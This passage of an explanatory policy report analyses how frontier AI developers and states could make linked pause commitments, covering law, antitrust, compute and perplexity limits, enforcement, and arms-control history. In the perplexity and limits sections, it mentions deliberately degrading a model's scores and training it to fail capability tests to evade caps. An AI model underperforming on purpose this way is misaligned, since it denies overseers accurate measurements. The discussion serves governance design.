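A statute binds developers that would never sign a contract, and a regulator can demand records that a rival could not. But the statute does not bind foreign developers beyond the government's reach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly turns a company's promise into a legal duty. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer gained $1 billion by breaking its promise, a deterrent fine would have to be more than two thousand times that maximum, given the error rates above. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that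 companies may submit one document for the law and follow another in practice.

Amodei's November essay proposes a stronger federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. WPXI reports that the pacing element would block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. States could generally set stricter rules. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through lack of reasonable care. This liability adds a further penalty, but it applies only after harm occurs, so it would not cover a secret training run that harms nobody.

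### Hardware that enforces the rules

All the devices so far punish a breach. A hardware lock would prevent it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding two components to AI chips:

- A guarantee processor watches what the chip is doing and checks it against a set of rules. If a job breaks the rules, the processor can stop it.
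- A secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and protects it against tampering.

The rules might cap the computing power used in one training run or require certain tests before a model can run. The processor can check compliance locally and report only the result, so the owner need not reveal the model or its data. Attestation, described earlier, proves to others what software a chip has loaded, whereas this system could also block that software from running.

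The guarantees are flexible because the parties can update the rules without replacing the chips. The companion paper on international security, mentioned in the first section, describes agreements in which the chips automatically enforce a shared set of rules and accept only updates with the right cryptographic signatures. The parties can require several signatures so nobody can change the rules alone.

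Suppose five governments each hold a key and an update needs four signatures. No single government can loosen the limits for its own companies or tighten them to cripple a rival. One government also cannot block an urgent repair, but two can. Four governments could still combine against the fifth, which might therefore insist that changes to a few rules need all five signatures.

Such a lock could enforce a linked commitment directly. The chips in each country could block large training runs as long as the other countries' chips kept sending signed reports of compliance. If the reports stopped, the limit would lift or the agreed response would begin without a political decision. A software fault could then have the same effect as a breach, so the parties would need time to investigate before either happened.

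No lock of this kind is ready to bind rival states. Petrie and colleagues describe the system as technically challenging, and their designs range from modified firmware to purpose-built hardware. Even if engineers finished the secure processor described earlier for existing chips, they would still have to manufacture it, convince hostile governments that it has no back door, and install it widely. A government could also leave some of its existing chips undeclared, so the parties would still have to search for them.

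### Why the agreement itself may be illegal

Most of these devices make an agreement between companies more explicit and more enforceable, which can also make it easier to attack in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts apply it in two ways:

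- Under the rule of reason, which covers most agreements between competitors, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.
- Under the per se rule, a court condemns the agreement without considering its justification. This applies to a narrow group of practices, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output.

A joint pause has the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court could treat it as a limit on output without considering the safety argument.

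That argument may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

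Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. Another difference is that the engineers' ban applied to every project, dangerous or not, whereas developers could pause only after a model failed an agreed test. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, even if the company might win.

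The risk depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead applies this to the versions of coordinated pausing described in the previous section:

| Form | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low, because section 1 requires an agreement |
| Each developer signs with a shared auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts another company's output |
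| Developers sign a contract with one another | High, with a risk of per se illegality |
| A statute requires the pause | Largely removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The terms that make a pause credible, such as duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving, also prove that an agreement exists and show what it says. The registry of conditional pledges described earlier would give a plaintiff much of the evidence needed for a case. If a court found the contract illegal, it would not enforce the penalties, so the developers could lose both the lawsuit and their means of holding each other to the pause.

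### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, before any company had signed a formal pause agreement, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the companies made an unlawful agreement, largely on 12 September. That day Amodei published his first pacing essay, and the leaders of the other three developers publicly agreed with him.

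In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions, but not to a company slowing down by its own choice. They also cite the July letter from AI companies' employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

Supporting a proposal in public is different from agreeing to carry it out, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The case has nevertheless continued. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in mid-November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The ruling did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

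To reassure a rival, a developer should state clearly what it will do if the rival does the same, but the suit gives it a legal reason to say as little as possible about how its plans depend on anyone else's.

### Proposed remedies

In September Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. The companies' requests apparently broadened, and by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

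The options give different degrees of protection:

| Remedy | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| General guidance | The agencies explain what cooperation they consider lawful | Courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research, and limits damages if the companies notify the government | A pause is hard to describe as joint research |
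| Statutory exemption | Protects approved conduct from antitrust suits | Congress has to define it, and it could shelter a cartel |
| Statutory duty to pause | Replaces the private agreement with a legal requirement | Congress has to pass it |

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise concludes that the research act offers only partial protection, so companies may need government involvement and perhaps new legislation. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The two views are compatible if "safety work" means testing and sharing information rather than agreeing to train more slowly.

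In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and defensive measures. It did not cover prices, output or business plans. A similar statement for AI could protect developers that warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but probably not an agreement about when to train the next model.

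### The case against a broad exemption

Critics fear that the largest developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

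This concern has some merit. A pause that stopped everyone at the same level would preserve the leaders' advantage over companies trying to catch up and spare them the cost of the next model. An exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only pauses that follow a failed safety test, rather than any slowdown the companies thought prudent, and if an outside body decided when work resumed.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, found little support for a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that new technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

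One respondent also objected to asking courts to balance safety against competition, arguing that *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise. On this view, guidance would be useful because it would clarify in advance what is allowed. But guidance cannot change the Supreme Court's decision, so it would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit more than the risk of losing a private one.

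Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He proposes a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and guidance on when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. He considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Official positions in the United States and Europe

Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered a meeting to frontier developers with concerns, but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department and the FTC had also opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, after withdrawing their previous guidelines in 2024.

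By early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have issued guidance on AI pacing. The Chamber's experts were still asking for it in mid-November. Officials had said that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation, but developers had no official statement that a joint pause would be lawful.

The European Union offers even less advance certainty. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions, and defend that judgement if a regulator or court challenges it. The only soft safe harbour the EU has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The EU's top antitrust official has also argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief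 Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A US waiver would not exempt companies that also sell in Europe from EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the EU market wherever they are signed.

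## Writing the linked terms: limits, triggers, responses and exits

Even if the law allowed rival developers to sign a joint pause, they would still have to agree on what it limits, when it starts, what happens after a suspected breach and how a party can leave.

### Computing power or capabilities

The most common proposal is to limit the computing power that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty drafted at MIRI, divides training runs into three groups:

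| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The ban is strict enough to prohibit anyone from training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) again. The draft also prohibits groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

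A fixed limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of computing that a company spends on making its models more capable. Companies would log every job with its chip-hours, classify it as capability work or something else, and publish the totals. In one example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Limiting the share also does not limit the total, so a company that cut its share from 66% to 20% and then expanded to 3.3 times as many chips would be doing as much capability research as before.

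Amodei prefers the capability thresholds described earlier to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, but he does not say what they should be. A capability threshold is tied to the danger itself, so better algorithms do not make it obsolete. But a developer can test for a capability only once a model has it, and tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

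### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies between the two. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

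log-perplexity = −(ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + … + ln *xₙ*) / *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, so it does about as well as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's own models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed sample of the company's code, which the models did not train on. The middle column below converts his figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

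| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but he expects further transformative abilities |

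OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out. He did not name a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

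Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, especially those from step-by-step reasoning. And no one knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability.

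The third weakness is serious because a limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity score would have allowed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed over that period. He also questions how much of the jump in mathematics was caused by better perplexity, since everything about the models was improving at once.

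Making scores comparable looks easier. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Where laboratories divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief suggested, they might have to report bits per byte, which measures the prediction error over a fixed amount of text. For example, if one model divides 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, and another divides them into 200 tokens and scores 0.95, the second predicts the text better despite its higher error per token, because its total error is 190 and the first model's is 200.

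Developers usually want a model to score as well as possible, but a cap would also give them a reason to make it score badly on purpose, because a bad score would let them continue. A developer could make a model systematically overconfident, which raises its perplexity without removing much of its ability, and reverse the change later. Evaluators would need access to the model itself to correct for this.

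The table compares the four possible limits:

| Limit on | When a verifier can measure it | What it misses | Easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per run | Before and during training | Better algorithms | Hide chips or split up a run |
| Share spent on capability research | Each month, from logs | Growth in total computing | Relabel research as safety work |
| Tested capabilities | Once the model has them | Dangers that nobody tests for | Train the model to fail |
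| Perplexity | During and after pretraining | Gains from later training and reasoning | Make predictions look worse |

A limit on computing power is the easiest for a rival to check, so it makes the best main limit. Perplexity and capability tests are more useful for deciding when to tighten it. Mowshowitz calls on every developer to publish its models' perplexity, though he notes that securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock offering ends.

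### If-then commitments

A duty can start on a date, when enough parties have joined, or when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The last is an if-then commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if the protections are not ready.

In the primer's main example, capability X is advising a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Safeguards Y must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer whose model has this capability must not deploy or even store it without both safeguards. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who never expects it can both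 sign, because the second person expects to do little more than some testing.

The difficulty is knowing when X has arrived. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can do. The primer suggests a series of cheaper substitutes:

1. Novices attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substance.
2. Novices get help from a human expert who plays the part of a future model, and researchers turn the conversations into test questions.
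3. The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. If it does badly, it is probably not a useful adviser.

Because such tests are approximate, the duty should start before the model reaches X. Suppose X corresponds to 80 points on a test, models gain 5 points a month, and developers test every three months. A model could then gain 15 points between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than 65.

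An if-then commitment isn't necessarily linked, since a company can make one without regard to its rivals. Developers link their commitments when one company's result creates duties for the others, as in coordinated pausing. Someone else must also be able to test the condition. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it no longer believed this, but only Anthropic can say when its beliefs have changed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. A rival relying on that pause would need to know how much improvement would end it.

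### Entry into force and the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how a starting condition can block an agreement. It bans all nuclear explosions, but takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. These were the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. As of 2025, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed.

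The list meant that no state with nuclear technology could stay out while the others were bound, but it also gave each of the 44 states a veto. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only 10%, while the chance that at least 40 would is 93%.

A preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions, but nobody can order an on-site inspection under the treaty while the deadlock keeps it from entering into force.

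An AI agreement could name only the parties it would be pointless without and let others join later. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach, starting with a coalition led by the United States and China. Countries outside the coalition can then delay only their own duties.

### What follows a suspected breach

A single alarm is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. Suppose a party thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and its check has a 50% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. One alarm raises the chance of cheating to only 34%, so a deal that ended at the first alarm would usually end when the rival was not cheating. A second, independent alarm raises the chance to 84%.

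The parties can use the first alarm to get better evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the organisation's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 of the council's 51 votes to go ahead. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections easier to start, but by 2025 no member had ever demanded one, perhaps because a public accusation can harm the accuser, who could also turn out to be wrong. If agreed signals triggered inspections automatically, no party would have to make the accusation.

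Inspections also have to be quick. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a dispute over access to an undeclared site could last up to 24 days. Uranium traces can last much longer, but an operator can delete a model in minutes. An AI agreement would need to preserve records and hardware as soon as an alarm went off.

If the inspection confirms a breach, the penalty can be proportional. In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (2011), Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou proposed linear compensation, which moves part of the burden from the other parties to whoever fell short. Each party's duty in the next round is

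target + *α* × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall),

where *α* sets how strict the rule is. Suppose three developers each promise to cut their training by 60 units, but C cuts by only 30. The average shortfall is 10. If *α* is 1, C must cut by 80 in the next round and the other two by 50 each, so the total is still 180. If everyone complies, all three duties then return to 60.

Suppose each unit a developer cuts lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by one half. By skipping one unit, C gains a half now. Next round it has to cut an extra two thirds of a unit for each unit of *α*, which lowers its payoff by 0.6*α* in today's terms if the discount factor is 0.9. An *α* of about 0.83 is therefore enough to deter C. If only half of all shortfalls are detected, *α* must be about 1.7.

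The other parties have little reason to waive this penalty, because it lightens their own duties. That avoids the temptation, described earlier, to treat every alarm as false and carry on. But the rule fits a slowdown better than a full stop, since a developer that must already stop completely has nothing left to cut. It also suits emissions better than AI, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, while the danger from AI may depend on the single most capable model. C also keeps whatever it learned while cheating.

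### Snapback in the Iran deal

Large penalties often need a political decision, which the offender's allies can block. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this by making the penalty the default. The United Nations had lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that vote, and Iran's allies could not use a veto to stop it.

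France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure, known as snapback, on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine votes needed. The sanctions returned by 28 September.

The procedure worked as written, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as legally void, and a restored sanction has less effect if large countries ignore it. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members answered that it was no longer a participant. An agreement should therefore specify who may trigger a penalty and whether a party that has left still can. The European countries also had a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Such a deadline can force a decision before the parties have finished negotiating.

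In a pause between developers, the equivalent rule would release the others after a fixed number of days unless they chose to stay. The offender then couldn't gain by prolonging the dispute. But an automatic release, like the return of sanctions, may end the deal it was meant to protect. Iran had warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

### Who decides

Disputes are easier to settle if inspectors determine whether a training run exceeded the limit and a separate panel decides what the other parties may do about it. The accused party should have no vote on either question, and the default response should apply if the panel hasn't decided by a set deadline.

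This is harder between two superpowers. MIRI's draft agreement gives authority to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so a vote without the accused would leave the accuser to judge its own case. The draft partly avoids this problem by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify compliance, which lets each reach its own conclusion, though the two may disagree.

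### Notice and expiry

A party that may leave overnight can prepare in secret and start racing before the others respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of its notice remained. A clause requiring a new full notice period after any suspension would have ruled out this argument.

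Every limit and inspection should also stay in force until the notice period ends, and the other parties should be allowed to leave on the same date. A party that leaves openly then gets no head start in training, although it could still use the notice period to buy chips and plan.

A fixed end date reassures parties that fear being trapped, but it weakens deterrence near the end. In the earlier example, each period of cooperation is worth 1, a breach gains 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Even with perfect detection, a party gains by cheating once fewer than four further periods remain, because three further periods are worth only 2.4. If the parties expect cheating at that point, they have less to lose by cheating earlier, so cooperation can break down earlier too. They can reduce this problem by deciding on renewal well before the deal expires. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for an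 initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Pachocki's version of the pause ends when safety research reaches a milestone. This ties the length of the pause to its purpose, but a developer that wants to resume has a reason to declare the milestone reached, so an independent body would have to judge whether it has been.

### Equal limits for unequal parties

The same rule can affect a leader and a follower very differently. Suppose the largest training runs at A, B and C so far are 100, 90 and 50 units:

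| Rule | A may train | B may train | C may train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everyone at their current size | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| One ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone may grow by 20% | 120 | 108 | 60 |

The freeze and equal percentage growth both keep C at half of A's size, but the growth widens the gap from 50 units to 60. The common ceiling lets C catch up. A will probably want the freeze and C the ceiling. They might compromise by letting C grow towards the ceiling in steps.

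MIRI acknowledges that under its draft agreement, the US would give up its lead in AI. It accepts this because it considers racing more dangerous. A US government that was less worried about extinction would be less willing to make that trade.

Countries outside the agreement limit how long any of these rules can last. The draft estimates that a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. It proposes offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions where those incentives fail.

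### Two draft treaties

A second design comes from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025). Their *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews earlier proposals and recommends what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a computing threshold could continue, but only under strict oversight. The two designs differ mainly in what happens by default:

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty |
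|---|---|---|
| Default | Large training runs stop | Large training runs continue under oversight |
| What changes it | Developers can proceed without catastrophic risk | Auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors at data centres, intelligence, checks on research | Audits of models, information security and company governance |
| Who decides | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
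| Enforcement | Legal bans, and sanctions where states refuse to join | The institutes can pause development |

Under MIRI's draft, developers may not train a larger model if nobody can tell whether it is safe. The conditional treaty lets development continue until someone finds a danger, so weak tests favour continued development. However, it requires much less of governments at the start, and they would lose less if the danger turned out to be remote.

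MIRI's own list of the agreement's drawbacks includes the loss of beneficial AI, greater risk of authoritarian control in some respects, secrets leaking through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. MIRI also says that the political will is missing and that technical advances could make the agreement less effective. The restrictions on research are a further problem because research is the activity for which no reliable technical check exists.

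The conditional treaty depends on the institutes agreeing. Most would belong to governments with companies competing in AI, and each might judge a foreign model more dangerous than a domestic one. The treaty also needs a definition of unacceptable risk that the institutes could apply under pressure.

Governments could also adopt the two in sequence, beginning with audits and agreeing in advance that a failed test would trigger a ban on larger runs. MIRI likewise describes a version of its agreement that builds up in stages.

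### Terms for three developers

Take A, B and C again, with largest runs of 100, 90 and 50 units. They could sign the following terms:

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| Limit | No training run above 100 units. Developers declare every run above 5 units in advance |
| Start | 30 days after A and B have signed and an auditor has counted their chips. C may join at any time |
| Signal | The auditor runs three independent checks on each developer every month |
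| Alarm | Two positive checks, or a credible report from staff, bring inspectors within 7 days |
| Decision | The auditor rules within 28 days of the alarm. If it cannot decide, each of the others may leave at once |
| Penalty | The offender stops the run, deletes the model, loses its bond, and starts no new run for twice as long as the breach lasted. If it refuses, the others may leave |
| Exit | 90 days' notice, with limits and inspections still in force. The others may leave on the same day |
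| Length | Two years, with a decision on renewal after one |
| Outsiders | If an outsider exceeds the limit, the limit rises to the outsider's level after 30 days unless all three vote to keep it |

First, suppose that B cheats by secretly starting a run of 200 units that will take five months. As in the earlier example of three checks, the two-of-three rule has a 50% chance of catching B in any month and a 0.7% chance of flagging an honest developer. An alarm in the first four months leaves time for a ruling before the run ends, and there is a 94% chance of at least one alarm in that period. If finishing in secret is worth $30 billion to B, a bond of about $2 billion is enough to make the attempt unprofitable on average.

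If the alarm comes at the end of the second month and the ruling takes the full 28 days, the breach has lasted about three months. B stops, deletes the model, loses the bond and starts nothing new for six months. A and C keep to the limit. B's researchers still remember what they learned, so the penalty doesn't fully restore the earlier balance. If B had tampered with two of the checks, only a report from its staff could have brought the inspectors in.

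Next, suppose that C is honest but installs new software, and two checks wrongly flag its customer service as training. C gives the inspectors its records, and they find the cause and clear C within two weeks. C pays nothing, and A and B stay within the limit throughout. Across the three developers, the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is about 23%. If inspectors clear four out of five, the chance that a false alarm gives the others a right to leave falls to about 5%. A has the most reason to use that right, because it is already at the limit while C still has room to grow. A will therefore press the auditor to call a doubtful case undecided.

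Finally, an outsider, D, releases a model that took 150 units to train. The limit would rise to 150 after 30 days. A and B could then match D but not overtake it, which keeps one release from starting an unlimited race. C would rather keep the limit at 100, because it has trained nothing above 50, but a single vote from A or B would be enough to raise it.

The parties would probably have to estimate the size of D's run, and if the estimate ranged from 120 to 180, A and B would argue for 180. The terms should therefore let the auditor choose the figure. They should also forbid A and B from selling D chips or sharing training methods with it, because either could help D exceed the limit in order to free itself from the limit. If D released a larger model every six months, the limit would rise each time, and the pause would become a slower race at a speed set by D. To prevent that, the three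 would have to bring D into the agreement or cut off its supply of chips, and they would probably need their governments' help to do either.

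## What agreements between states with little inspection achieved

The terms for three developers assume an auditor who runs monthly checks and inspectors who can arrive within a week. States have often agreed to restrain themselves with much less inspection. This section covers five historical cases and then the recent US-China statements and talks on AI. In the historical cases, what one side could see of the other ranged from almost nothing, as with Soviet germ laboratories, to the inside of missile bases.

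### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. Both carried on, and Soviet tests resumed that autumn. Meanwhile President Eisenhower had offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and all three countries stopped.

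The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for 34 months between 1958 and 1961 without signing an agreement. Each country's restraint depended on what the others did, and each watched for explosions with its own seismographs and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. Tests in the atmosphere were very hard to hide, but small underground tests were easier because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph.

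The declarations also never defined what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961 scientists at Los Alamos carried out a few dozen experiments whose nuclear yield was less than that of a pound of explosive. The US government did not count these as tests, the Soviet Union had no way to detect them, and the public learned of them only in the 1980s.

At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to announce any decision first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet leaders later gave the French tests as one reason for ending the moratorium. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again. He announced the decision at the end of August, and the Soviet Union set off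 its first explosion on 1 September and more than 50 others within about two months. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but took until April 1962 to begin a series in the atmosphere.

Detection was almost immediate but gave the United States little protection, because the Soviet preparations did not break any promise. AI developers would face the same problem if one of them could assemble chips and data for a huge training run during a pause and then leave without notice.

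In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty therefore covered roughly the tests each side could detect without inspections.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

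President Nixon gave up US biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, turned this into a general ban on developing, producing or stockpiling them. Each member is bound whatever the others do, although it may leave with three months' notice. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

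The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

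The convention had been in force for 14 years before anyone from inside the programme gave Western governments a detailed account of it. If breaches took an average of 14 years to detect, the chance of detecting one would be about 7% a year. One case is not enough to establish that rate, but 7% is far below the 33% needed in the earlier example, where a breach gained three times the value of one period's cooperation.

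The lack of inspections also hid compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was running a secret programme too. The United States had in fact stopped, but this didn't reassure the Soviets because they couldn't see it.

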